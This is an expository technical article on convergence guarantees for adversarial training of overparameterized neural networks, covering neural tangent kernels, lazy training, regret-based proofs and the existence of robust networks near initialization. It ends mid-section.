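# Convergence guarantees for adversarial training of overparameterized neural networks

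## Adversarial training, wide networks and the lazy regime

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. An attacker who knows the weights of an ordinarily trained image classifier can usually turn a correct answer into a wrong one by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. At each step of adversarial training, an attack algorithm perturbs the training inputs to increase the current network's loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. A gradient step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed inputs.

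When the network is large enough, adversarial training tends to steadily reduce the loss on attacked training points. The reason is not obvious, because the loss is non-convex in the weights and non-concave in the input, so the training and the attack could each get stuck at a poor local optimum. Since 2019, theorists have proved that training succeeds in one setting, where the network has a very wide hidden layer and its weights stay close to their random starting values. These proofs build on earlier ones about ordinary training, so it helps to see the earlier argument first, and where it fails for adversarial training.

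### The objective and three ways to measure success

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem. Their version averages over the whole data distribution. For a finite training set of n inputs x_i with labels y_i it becomes

min over W of (1/n) Σ_i [ max over x′ in B(x_i) of ℓ(f(W, x′), y_i) ]

Here W stands for the weights, f(W, x) for the network's output and ℓ for the loss. The perturbation set B(x_i) is the set of points an attacker may substitute for x_i. It is usually a ball around x_i, whose radius is called the perturbation radius. Balls around points with different labels must not overlap, since otherwise some x′ would need two labels.

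The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, usually approached with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the ball and repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point.

PGD gives no guarantee of finding the true maximum, so there are really two training losses to keep apart, as Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, do. Write A(W, x_i) for the point that the attack returns. The surrogate loss is the average loss at those points:

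L_sur(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(W, A(W, x_i)), y_i)

The worst-case robust loss L_rob(W) is the average of the highest loss in each ball, and the min-max problem minimizes it over W. L_sur never exceeds L_rob. Robust test error is the probability that a new input has some point in its perturbation set that the network misclassifies.

Suppose there are two training points, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the network predicts the sign of its output f, and the loss is |f − y|.

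| Training point | Loss at the original input | Loss where the attack ends up | Highest loss in the ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x_1, label +1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| x_2, label −1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The surrogate loss is 0.3 and the worst-case robust loss is 0.8. The attack missed a point in the second ball that the network misclassifies with output +0.2. If 350 of 1,000 fresh inputs have a misclassified point in their balls, the robust test error is about 0.35, which neither training loss measures.

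In practice, a given attack can fall short of the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured 93.2% test accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, but only 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. A theorem about the surrogate loss applies only to the attack used to define that loss.

### Why wide networks barely move

Most of the theory starts from a network with one hidden layer:

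f(W, x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x)

The sum runs over m hidden neurons, and m is the width. Each neuron has a weight vector w_r and an output sign a_r, which is +1 or −1. The activation σ is typically the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), so a neuron is "on" for an input when w_r·x is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. The inputs have length 1. Training begins from random Gaussian w_r and random signs, and it changes only the w_r. Because the signs are random, the m terms largely cancel, and dividing by √m leaves a starting output of ordinary size. (Gao and colleagues pair each neuron with a copy of opposite sign, which makes the starting output exactly zero.)

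A wide network can change its output by a lot while no single neuron changes much, because thousands of small weight changes can all push the output in the same direction. Suppose the output at some x must rise by 1. About half of the m neurons are active at x. If the weight vector of each active neuron moves a distance 2/√m in the direction a_r x, that neuron adds (1/√m)·(2/√m) = 2/m to the output, and m/2 of them add 1. With m = 10,000, each of these weight vectors moves by 0.02, whereas its initial length in 100 dimensions is about 10.

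Small moves make the network nearly linear in its weights. The first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights W₀ is

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ∇_W f(W₀, x)·(W − W₀)

and for a ReLU network the only source of error is neurons that switch on or off along the way. A neuron that moves by 0.02 can switch at x only if w_r·x started within 0.02 of zero, which happens to about 1.6% of Gaussian weights. That makes some 160 neurons out of 10,000, each contributing an error of at most 0.0002, so the total error is at most about 0.03 on a change of 1. Doing the same sum for general m gives an error that shrinks like 1/√m. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove a bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, for networks with smooth activations, and it holds over the whole of training.

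The right-hand side of the expansion is the linearized network. It is linear in W but still a non-linear function of x, and its behaviour under gradient descent depends on the inner products of weight gradients at pairs of inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave the function that returns these inner products its name, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. They proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. For the ReLU network above, the limiting kernel is

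K(x, x′) = x·x′ × (probability that a random neuron is on for both x and x′)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a gradient step at x′ changes the output at x. For two inputs of length 1 at angle θ, it equals cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π), which is 1/2 when the inputs coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) notes that a model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training lazy when the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linearization. They argued that laziness depends more on the scale of the model's output than on the network's width. Almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Conversely, if the factor 1/√m in the two-layer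 network is replaced with 1/m, each neuron has to move by a constant amount to change the output by a constant amount, however wide the network is, so training is not lazy even at infinite width.

Whether training stays lazy also depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero only as the outputs grow to infinity, so with ordinary hard labels the weights eventually leave the neighbourhood of their initial values W₀. Plenk and colleagues show that training stays lazy with a penalty on the distance from W₀, or with softened labels that give every class some positive probability. Stopping after a set number of steps, as in Gao and colleagues' theorems, also avoids the problem.

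### The convergence proof for ordinary training

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent drives the training loss of this two-layer ReLU network to zero. Their loss is the squared error, and the cleanest version of the argument uses infinitely small steps. Collect the outputs on the n training inputs into a vector u(t) and the labels into y. The chain rule gives

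du/dt = H(t)(y − u(t))

where H(t) is the n-by-n matrix of tangent kernel values between training inputs at time t. Everything hangs on the smallest eigenvalue of H(t). If it stays above some positive number, every component of the error y − u shrinks at a guaranteed rate and the loss falls geometrically. If it hits zero, there is some pattern of errors that training cannot correct. At infinite width, call the smallest eigenvalue λ₀. Du and colleagues show that it is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.

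At finite width the matrix moves, so the proof has to show that it doesn't move much. The argument goes as follows.

1. At the start, with m at least of order n²/λ₀² (up to a logarithm), H(0) is close to its infinite-width limit, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ₀.
2. H changes only when neurons switch on or off. As long as no weight vector has moved farther than a radius R of order λ₀/n², few neurons have switched, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
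3. While that eigenvalue bound holds, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t). Gradients shrink with the error, so the whole path is short: no weight vector travels more than √n·‖y − u(0)‖/(√m·λ₀).
4. Choose m so large that the distance in step 3 is smaller than R.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other, since the kernel bound requires the weights to stay close to their initial values, and the weights stay close only if the kernel bound holds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes how a bootstrap argument resolves this circularity. The argument considers the longest time interval over which the kernel bound holds. The weights stay strictly inside the radius R throughout that interval, so the bound cannot fail at its end, and the interval must be infinite. Zhao also points out that the kernel may change during training as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays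 above a positive constant.

Step 4 determines the width the proof needs. A width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴ is enough for a fixed chance of failure, and the same width works for gradient descent with finite steps if they are small enough. With n = 1,000 that exceeds 10¹⁸ neurons, so the bound is not practical advice. The mechanism is more believable than the number, because Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels and found that in wider networks, training converged faster, fewer neurons switched, and the largest distance moved by any weight vector was smaller.

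### Why the proof breaks under attack

In adversarial training, the vector u(t) no longer refers to fixed inputs. At step t the algorithm computes attacked points, takes a gradient step on the loss at those points, and then discards them. The gradient treats the attacked points as if they did not depend on the weights, as Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*. At step t + 1 the attack returns different points, so the progress made at step t was on points no longer in use. The equation for du/dt therefore gains a term for the motion of the inputs, which the kernel does not control.

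Requiring a well-conditioned kernel on every point the attack could return can't repair this, because a ball contains points arbitrarily close together. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix is about θ/(2π). The factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the width is therefore above 10¹¹ at θ = 0.01 and goes to infinity as θ goes to zero.

Gao and colleagues note that the surrogate loss also need not be continuous in the weights. For example, an attack might compute the slope of the loss at the original input and jump to the edge of the ball in the uphill direction. The loss could be 0.2 at the left edge, 0.9 at the right edge, and almost flat at the original input. If it rises slightly to the left there, the attack goes left and the surrogate loss is 0.2. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can make it rise slightly to the right instead, and the surrogate loss then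 jumps to 0.9. A proof that each small step reduces the loss by a fixed fraction cannot work for such a function.

The worst-case robust loss is better behaved, staying near 0.9 throughout the example. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, guarantees that the gradient taken at the worst point of each ball gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues use it to motivate adversarial training but acknowledge that its conditions fail here, because ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss still fell in their experiments.

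The linearization error estimated above, about 0.03 at width 10,000, is for an input fixed before the random weights are drawn. An attacker picks the input after seeing the weights, and can search for one where unusually many neurons are about to switch. The approximation therefore has to hold at all inputs simultaneously. Zhang and colleagues point out that extending the probability bounds from the ordinary proofs to every input would require a width exponential in the input dimension.

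For any fixed attacked input, however it was produced, the network's output is still close to a linear function of the weights W. Gao and colleagues used this fact to prove the first convergence theorem for adversarial training, with a regret bound from online learning in place of the smallest-eigenvalue argument of earlier proofs.

The first question is whether adversarial training of a wide network reaches low robust loss, and whether that means the surrogate loss, measured against the attack used in training, or the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations. The second is how large the network must be. It has to fit the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each training point, not only the point itself, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD collapsed into predicting a single class for every input. Staying robust on unseen inputs may require a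 still larger network.

The last question is whether any of these answers hold once the weights move far from their initial values, as they seem to in networks that perform well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image networks. The networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy when trained normally, but only 61.7% and 56.7% when forced into the lazy regime. The gap depends on the design, but it remains even for a linearized network built for the purpose, for which the same paper cites 77.4%. Theory has been slow to extend beyond the lazy regime. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), whose results rest on the infinite-width limit, still leaves finite width and a kernel that changes during training to future work.

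## How the convergence proof works

Gao and colleagues treated training as a repeated game, rather than trying to show that each step lowers one fixed loss. In each round, the learner picks weights and an opponent replies with a loss function, which can be different every time. Online learning, the theory of such games, already had a bound on how badly gradient descent can do in them. Most of the convergence proof shows that adversarial training meets the conditions of that bound.

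### Training as a game

In round t, the learner chooses weights W_t. The opponent sees them and chooses a loss function L_t, and the learner incurs the loss L_t(W_t). L_t can be unrelated to the loss functions in earlier rounds, and it can be high everywhere, so no strategy can guarantee a low loss. Theorists therefore measure regret, which is the learner's average loss over T rounds minus the average loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight.

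Some sensible-looking strategies can have very high regret, such as playing in each round whatever would have done best on all earlier rounds. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives an example. The weights are a single number x between −1 and 1, and the loss in each round is x times a slope. The slopes run −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. From the second round, the strategy alternates between x = 1 and x = −1 and loses 1 every time, while a player who stays at x = 0 has zero loss. The equivalent in adversarial training would be to refit the network from scratch to every attacked point collected so far. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it takes only a small step in response to each new loss function.

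Adversarial training fits the game as follows. In round t the attack computes a point A(W_t, x_i) for each training input, and the opponent's function is the loss at those points:

L_t(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(W, A(W_t, x_i)), y_i)

The attacked points depend on W_t and stay fixed while W varies. At W = W_t, this function equals the surrogate loss L_sur(W_t), and its gradient there is exactly the one adversarial training uses, because the algorithm also treats the attacked points as constants.

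The jumps in the surrogate loss also no longer affect the proof. If a tiny weight change moves the attack to the opposite edge of a ball, the opponent has played different functions in consecutive rounds, which is allowed.

### The regret bound

Suppose for now that every L_t is convex in the weights. Pick any comparison weights W*, and follow the squared distance from the learner's weights to W*. With step size η and gradient g_t, the update is W_{t+1} = W_t − ηg_t, and expanding the square gives

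‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η g_t·(W_t − W*) + η²‖g_t‖²

A convex function lies above its tangent plane, so

g_t·(W_t − W*) ≥ L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*)

Putting the second line into the first and rearranging,

L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ (‖W_t − W*‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − W*‖²)/(2η) + η‖g_t‖²/2

The left side is the learner's loss in round t minus the loss W* would have had in that round. If this difference is large, the distance to W* must have shrunk. The distance starts at some finite value and cannot fall below zero, so the learner's loss cannot keep exceeding that of W* by a large amount.

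Now add up the inequality over T rounds. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and the last, and the last only helps. If W* lies within R of the starting weights and no gradient is longer than G, dividing by T leaves

average of [L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*)] ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

This is the regret bound for online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced. The derivation uses only the convexity of L_t and the length of its gradient, so the bound holds however L_t is chosen. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) applies it to opponents who adapt to the learner's choices, as an attack does. With a constant step size, the weights also don't have to stay inside a bounded region.

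The first term falls as η grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest at η = R/(G√T), where it equals RG/√T. With R = 10, G = 1 and a target of 0.1, this requires T = (10/0.1)² = 10,000 steps with η = 10/100 = 0.1, and each term contributes 0.05. The value G = 1 is realistic for a two-layer network whose output is scaled by 1/√m. The output's gradient with respect to one neuron's weights has length at most 1/√m if the activation's slope is at most 1, so the gradient over all m neurons has length at most 1, and a loss such as |f − y| doesn't increase that length.

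Halving the target to 0.05 quadruples the number of steps to 40,000. This is much slower than the geometric decrease in the proof for ordinary training, but no algorithm for the general game can improve on it by more than a constant factor. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* proves this with an opponent who plays linear functions with random signs. No learner can expect to gain anything against random signs, but over T rounds the signs end up unbalanced by about √T, and the best fixed choice in hindsight benefits from the imbalance. A real attack need not behave this way, so actual training may be faster than the bound.

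### Why any attack is allowed

The regret bound compares the learner with W* on the functions L_t, and those still depend on the attack. One further inequality removes the dependence. The point A(W_t, x_i) lies in the perturbation set B(x_i), wherever the attack put it, so the loss of W* at that point is at most the highest loss of W* anywhere in B(x_i). Averaging over the training points gives, for every round,

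L_t(W*) ≤ L_rob(W*)

Since L_t(W_t) is the surrogate loss, the regret bound becomes

average of L_sur(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The right side no longer depends on the attack. Suppose there are two training points, and the highest loss of W* is 0.1 in one ball and 0.2 in the other. Then L_rob(W*) = 0.15. The attack is computed against W_t, not W*, so its points may be easy or hard for W*, but the loss of W* on them averages at most 0.15. With R = 10 and G = 1, the average surrogate loss over the 10,000 steps is at most 0.25.

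Jumping from edge to edge does not help an attack, because W* has low loss at both edges. The attack can be PGD, a single gradient step, random noise, or a function that returns x_i unchanged. If it returns x_i unchanged, L_sur is the ordinary training loss, and the result is true but has no bearing on robustness. If the attack always finds the exact maximum, L_sur equals L_rob, and the result bounds the worst-case robust loss. Gao and colleagues remark that a stronger attack in training gives a stronger guarantee.

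### From convex functions to networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, but the loss of the linearized network is, because its output at any fixed input is linear in W and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Near the starting weights W₀, the real network is almost linear, so its loss satisfies the tangent-plane inequality up to an error. This error enters in every round, so longer training does not reduce its average. Only more width makes it smaller, which is why the theorems have width conditions.

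Gao and colleagues prove two versions of the convergence result. Both assume that the loss is a smooth, convex function of the network's output with bounded slope, and that training inputs and attacked inputs have length 1, so the attacker can only move an input along the surface of a sphere.

**Deep ReLU networks, with projection.** The network has H trained layers of m neurons each (H is now a number, not the kernel matrix), between a random input layer and a random output layer that stay fixed. After every gradient step the algorithm checks whether any layer's weight matrix has moved farther than R/√m from its starting value, and if so it moves that matrix back to the nearest point within the limit. Let W* be the network in this region with the lowest worst-case robust loss. If m is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and at least of order d², where d is the input dimension, then after order R²H²/ε²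 steps, with high probability,

lowest L_sur(W_t) over the run ≤ L_rob(W*) + ε

The projection keeps the weights in the region where the linearity error is bounded. The regret argument still holds because W* also lies in that region, and projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it.

The exponents in the width condition come from the linearity error, which is of order R^{4/3}H^{5/2}/m^{1/6} up to a logarithm. Keeping this error below ε requires m of order R⁸H¹⁵/ε⁶, and the remaining factor RH/ε absorbs the logarithm. For R = 1, H = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the condition requires about 6.6 × 10¹¹ neurons per layer. Each trained layer is an m-by-m matrix, so it would have about 4 × 10²³ weights. With H = 3, the width rises to about 4 × 10¹⁴.

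A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Gao and colleagues found this dependence on depth unsatisfying, because extra layers sometimes make a problem easier, but here they can only make the bound worse. The reviewer attributed this to the theory describing the architecture only through H. Gao and colleagues concede the point in the paper.

The required width and number of steps don't depend explicitly on the number of training points n, whereas the proof for ordinary training needed a width of order n⁶. The regret argument doesn't use the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix, so it doesn't matter how close together the attacked points are. The result still depends on the data through L_rob(W*), since fitting more balls may require a larger R.

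**Two-layer networks with a smooth activation, without projection.** This theorem omits the projection step, which practitioners do not use. It covers the two-layer network of the previous section with an activation whose slope changes gradually, which excludes ReLU. The region is now ‖W − W₀‖ ≤ R for all weights together. The same inequality as before holds if the width is of order R⁴/ε² and the step size is of order ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the width is about a million neurons, and each neuron moves by 0.01 if the movement is spread evenly.

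Because of smoothness, changing the weights from W to W′ changes the gradient of the output by at most a constant times ‖W − W′‖/√m. This bound holds deterministically for all weights and every input of length 1. The linearity error in the tangent-plane inequality is therefore of order ‖W_t − W*‖²/√m, which is of order R²/√m while the weights stay within a few multiples of R. The width condition is R²/√m ≤ ε.

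The weights still have to stay within a few multiples of R from W₀, but without projection nothing forces them to. The proof therefore sets a boundary at distance 3R from W₀ and considers two cases.

1. The weights stay inside the boundary for the whole run. The linearity error is small throughout, and the regret bound applies.
2. The weights cross the boundary at some step. At that step they are at least 2R from W*, because W* is within R of W₀. At the start they were at most R from W*, so they have moved away from it. But a step on which the learner pays noticeably more than L_rob(W*) brings the weights closer to W*, apart from the small error. So on some earlier step the surrogate loss must have been within ε of L_rob(W*) or below it, and that is all the theorem claims.

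The boundary is set at 3R so that the linearity error alone cannot carry the weights across it. Over the run, that error could increase the squared distance to W* by a factor of about e ≈ 2.7, but to reach the boundary the distance would have to grow from R to 2R, which increases its square by a factor of 4. If the weights do cross the boundary, the theorem doesn't cover what happens afterward.

### ReLU networks without projection

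Zhang and colleagues removed the projection for the ordinary two-layer ReLU network. The smooth bound does not apply there because a ReLU neuron switches on or off abruptly. However, at a given input x, with high probability over the random starting weights, few neurons are close enough to zero to switch.

The attacker picks inputs after the random draw, so the number of neurons close to zero must be small for every input simultaneously. A single input with unusually many such neurons would spoil the proof, because the theorem covers every attack, including one that returns that input in every round.

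Their network has output weights of ±1/m^{1/3}, and its hidden weights and biases start as random numbers with variance 1/m. They call the linearized version, without the small starting output, a pseudo-network. They prove that the network and the pseudo-network differ by at most order R²/m^{1/6} when no neuron has moved farther than R/m^{2/3} from its starting weights. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})), where Ω hides a constant factor, this bound holds for all such weights and all inputs simultaneously.

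1. Fix an input x. A neuron can switch only if its starting value w_r·x + b_r is within R/m^{2/3} of zero. That value has a spread of about 1/√m, so the chance is of order R/m^{1/6}, and about R·m^{5/6} of the m neurons are at risk. Which ones are at risk depends only on x and the starting weights, so the count covers every place training could take the weights within the region. Each neuron at risk contributes an error of at most order R/m, and together they contribute order R²/m^{1/6}.
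2. The neurons start out independent, so the count almost never strays far above its average. The probability that it does is exp(−Ω(m^{5/6})). The starting output is a sum of terms with random signs, and it exceeds order 1/m^{1/6} with probability at most exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})). This is the weaker of the two estimates, so it sets the overall failure probability at x.
3. Choose a grid of inputs fine enough that every allowed input is within 1/m of a grid point. Such a grid has about exp(O(d log m)) points. By the union bound, the probability that the approximation fails at any grid point is at most the number of points times the failure probability at one, or exp(O(d log m) − Ω(m^{1/3})). This is tiny as soon as m^{1/3} comfortably exceeds d log m, which takes a width somewhat above d³.
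4. Between grid points both functions change very little. The pseudo-network can jump, since its neurons also switch as x moves, but only about √m of them can do so within a distance of 1/m.

The proof works only if the failure probability in step 2 is small enough to offset the number of grid points. With d = 100 and all the hidden constants set to 1, a width of m = 2 × 10¹⁰ gives a grid of about e^2372 points and a failure probability of e^−2714 at each point, so the union bound limits the total failure probability to about e^−342. The proofs for ordinary training need only a failure probability that is exponentially small in a power of log m. If that probability were exp(−(log m)²), the union bound would require log m > 100, or a width above 10⁴³, and the required width would grow exponentially with d.

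Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks also uses a grid. They observe that a small change in the input has the same effect on the hidden layers as a small change in the first trained weight matrix. Bounds that hold for all nearby weights therefore also hold for all nearby inputs. The condition that m be at least of order d² compensates for the number of grid points.

With the approximation in hand, Zhang and colleagues run the regret argument on the pseudo-network, whose losses are exactly convex. Since training updates the real network, they also have to show that the two gradients nearly agree. The gradients differ only in neurons that have switched for at least one of the n attacked points, and those are at most order n·m^{7/8} of the m neurons. The result is that for step size of order ε/m^{1/3}, T of order R²/ε², and a width polynomial in n, d, R and 1/ε,

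average of L_sur(W_t) over the T steps ≤ L_rob(W*) + ε

for every W* in the region. This is a slightly stronger conclusion than the one Gao and colleagues state, because it bounds the average and not only the lowest value.

They avoid projection with a cruder argument than the two-case one. The gradient for a single neuron is never longer than 1/m^{1/3}, so in T steps no neuron can move farther than ηT/m^{1/3}, which is of order R²/(ε·m^{2/3}). If m is at least (R²/ε)²⁴, that distance is still inside the zone where the gradients agree. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this means 10⁷² neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues' smooth network needed a million for the same values. The explicit width in the proof also contains a factor of n⁸, which looks too small because the proof drops a factor of T when it sums one of the error terms. Restoring that factor turns n⁸ into (nR²/ε²)⁸. The required width is still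 polynomial, which is enough for the theorem as stated.

### What exactly is guaranteed

A bound on the average implies that at least one step did as well as the average. It implies nothing about the last step. An average of 0.1 over 10,000 steps is compatible with a loss of 0 for the first 9,000 and a loss of 1 for the final 1,000. In practice this is a small problem for the training loss, because training computes the surrogate loss at each step anyway and one can keep the weights from the best one. (Robustness on new inputs can also get worse as training continues, which is a separate matter.)

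Averaging the weights over the run, a standard technique in convex optimization, only partly works here. For the linearized network, L_rob is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex, so if the attack always finds the exact maximum, the robust loss of the averaged weights is no higher than the average loss over the run. A heuristic attack may return points for the averaged weights that it never returned during training, in which case the argument gives no guarantee.

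The bound also covers only the n training points and the attack used in training. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues objected that both papers guarantee robustness only against the attack the network trained on, and considered robustness against the strongest attack much more important. Gao and colleagues list extending the guarantee to other attacks as an open problem. If the training attack always comes within 0.05 of the highest loss in each ball, then L_rob is at most L_sur + 0.05. But nobody has such a guarantee for PGD on a real network, and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network did worse against PGD with more steps and restarts.

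Training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss avoids the dependence on an attack. Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, an interval that contains every value a neuron can take as the input varies over its perturbation set. It then uses these intervals to compute a loss that is never below the worst case. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient descent on this bound reaches zero robust training error at a geometric rate for a wide two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss, provided the perturbation radius is sufficiently small. The regret theorems have no such condition, although a larger radius may well raise L_rob(W*).

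The regret argument gives no information about L_rob(W*) itself. With the paired initialization of Gao and colleagues, the starting network outputs zero everywhere, so its worst-case robust loss is exactly 1 for labels ±1 and the loss |f − y|. If no network within R of the start does better, the theorem guarantees only a surrogate loss of at most 1 + ε, which the untrained network already achieves. Increasing R can only lower L_rob(W*), but the number of steps then grows as R², and the required width grows as R⁴ in the smooth two-layer theorem and R⁹ in the deep one. The bound therefore shows that adversarial training succeeds only if a network with low worst-case robust loss exists at a moderate distance from the random start.

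## Why a robust network exists close to the starting weights

The regret bound is useful only if some W* near the random start has a low worst-case robust loss. A proof only has to show that such weights exist, so it can construct them in any way, even if gradient descent would never reach them.

The network with weights W* must output nearly y_i on the whole ball around every x_i, while each neuron's weights stay close to their starting values. Gao and colleagues look for such a network in the function space of the NTK. Zhang and colleagues construct an explicit robust function and show that a wide network can approximate it.

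### What a network near the start can represent

Let Δ_r be the movement of neuron r away from its starting weights w_r. If the starting output is zero, the linearized network outputs

(1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ′(w_r·x)(Δ_r·x)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation (for ReLU, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off). Suppose every neuron moves by Δ_r = a_r v(w_r)/√m, where v is a fixed rule that turns a neuron's starting weights into a direction and a length. The signs cancel because a_r² = 1, and the output becomes an average over neurons:

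(1/m) Σ_r σ′(w_r·x)(v(w_r)·x)

As the width grows, this average approaches its expected value over a random Gaussian w. Each rule v therefore defines a function of x that a wide enough network approximates closely. If v never returns a vector longer than B, each neuron moves at most B/√m, and all the weights together move at most B, whatever the width.

For example, the rule v(w) = σ′(w·z)z moves every neuron that is active on the input z toward z. The function it defines is the kernel K(x, z). Weighted sums of these rules for different points z define weighted sums of kernels, and these sums, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the NTK. The norm of a function in this space is the smallest root-mean-square length of any v that produces it, so it measures how far an infinitely wide network has to move its weights to represent the function.

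### The proof from the kernel's function space

Gao and colleagues assume that for every ε > 0, this space (the RKHS) contains a robust function f, meaning that |f(x′) − y_i| ≤ ε for every training point i and every x′ in B(x_i) (Assumption 5.2). The rest of the proof, given below for a loss whose slope is at most 1, turns f into a network of finite width.

1. Take f within ε/3 of the label on every ball.
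2. Replace f with a function g whose rule v has bounded length. The rule for f may return arbitrarily long vectors for some rare neurons. A finite sum of kernels has a bounded rule if σ′ is bounded, and such sums come arbitrarily close to f in norm. They are then also close to f at every input, because |f(x)| is at most the norm of f times √K(x, x). So some finite sum g is within ε/3 of f everywhere.
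3. Draw the random starting weights and let each neuron follow the rule for g. The linearized network differs from g by at most order B√d/√m, simultaneously at all inputs of length 1.
4. Pass from the linearized network to the real one. For a smooth activation the difference is of order B²/√m.

The errors from steps 3 and 4 together account for the last ε/3. If the weights move a distance R, which is of order B, step 4 requires a width of order R⁴/ε² and step 3 requires a width of order R²d/ε². The theorem omits the step 3 requirement because the step 4 requirement is stronger once R² exceeds d. With R = 10, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, both widths are about a million, ignoring constants.

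By their Theorem 5.2, for any dataset and perturbation sets that satisfy the assumption, there is an R such that, at width of order R⁴/ε² and with probability at least 0.99, some network within distance R of the start has worst-case robust loss at most ε. The training theorem for smooth two-layer networks has the same width condition, so the two theorems combine to give their Corollary 5.1, which guarantees that the lowest surrogate loss over a run of order R²/ε² steps of plain gradient descent is at most ε.

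R depends on the data, the perturbation sets and ε, but not on the width. The proof gives no formula for R, because step 2 shows that a suitable g exists but not how long the vectors in its rule are. A million neurons are enough if R is 10, but Corollary 5.1 doesn't rule out R = 10⁵⁰.

### When the assumption can be proved

A reviewer of Gao and colleagues' paper wrote that, because the NTK is so complicated, it was not clear whether the assumption was likely to hold. If the assumption only requires that a suitable function exists, it can be proved for some kernels. When balls with different labels do not touch, there is a continuous function equal to y_i on each ball. The function space of a universal kernel contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function, so the assumption holds for universal kernels.

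The same argument works for deeper networks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* shows that for infinitely wide ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and bias terms, the function space of the kernel on the unit cube is a Sobolev space. A Sobolev space contains the functions whose derivatives, up to some order, have finite average square. We can choose an infinitely differentiable function that equals y_i on each ball, and such a function belongs to every Sobolev space on the cube. The kernel's function space therefore contains a robust function. The paper covers ordinary training for regression and does not include this conclusion.

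What matters for the width is the norm, and here the dimension causes trouble. Gao and colleagues work out one case in full, the quadratic ReLU σ(z) = max(z, 0)². They cite a result that a function belongs to the RKHS if its derivatives up to some order s ≥ (d + 3)/2 are all bounded, and that its norm is then at most a constant times that bound. (The space also ties a function's value at −x to its value at x. Appending a constant coordinate to every input removes this restriction.)

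For d = 100, the result needs a bound on the first 52 derivatives. Suppose a function equals +1 on one ball and −1 on another ball 0.1 away. Between them it must change by 2 over a distance of 0.1, starting with all its derivatives at zero. By Taylor's theorem, its 52nd derivative must somewhere reach 2 · 52!/0.1⁵², or about 10¹²⁰. The result gives only an upper bound on the norm, though, and a function that varies a little on each ball might have a smaller norm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation results are in general exponential in the dimension and offer only qualitative guidance.

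### Where the exponent d + 1 comes from

For the quadratic ReLU, Gao and colleagues need a version of the sampling step with an explicit width, which they take from earlier work by Francis Bach. He showed that the squared error, averaged over the whole sphere, can be brought below E with a number of random neurons proportional to 1/E, up to a logarithmic factor.

An attacker could look for the one input where the error is large, so a small average error is not enough. Suppose the error exceeds ε at some input x. The error's slope is at most some L, so the error stays above ε/2 at every input within ε/(2L) of x. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions is (d − 1)-dimensional, so this patch covers a fraction of the surface proportional to ε^(d−1). The squared error on the patch is at least ε²/4, so the patch alone adds at least an amount proportional to ε² · ε^(d−1) = ε^(d+1) to the average.

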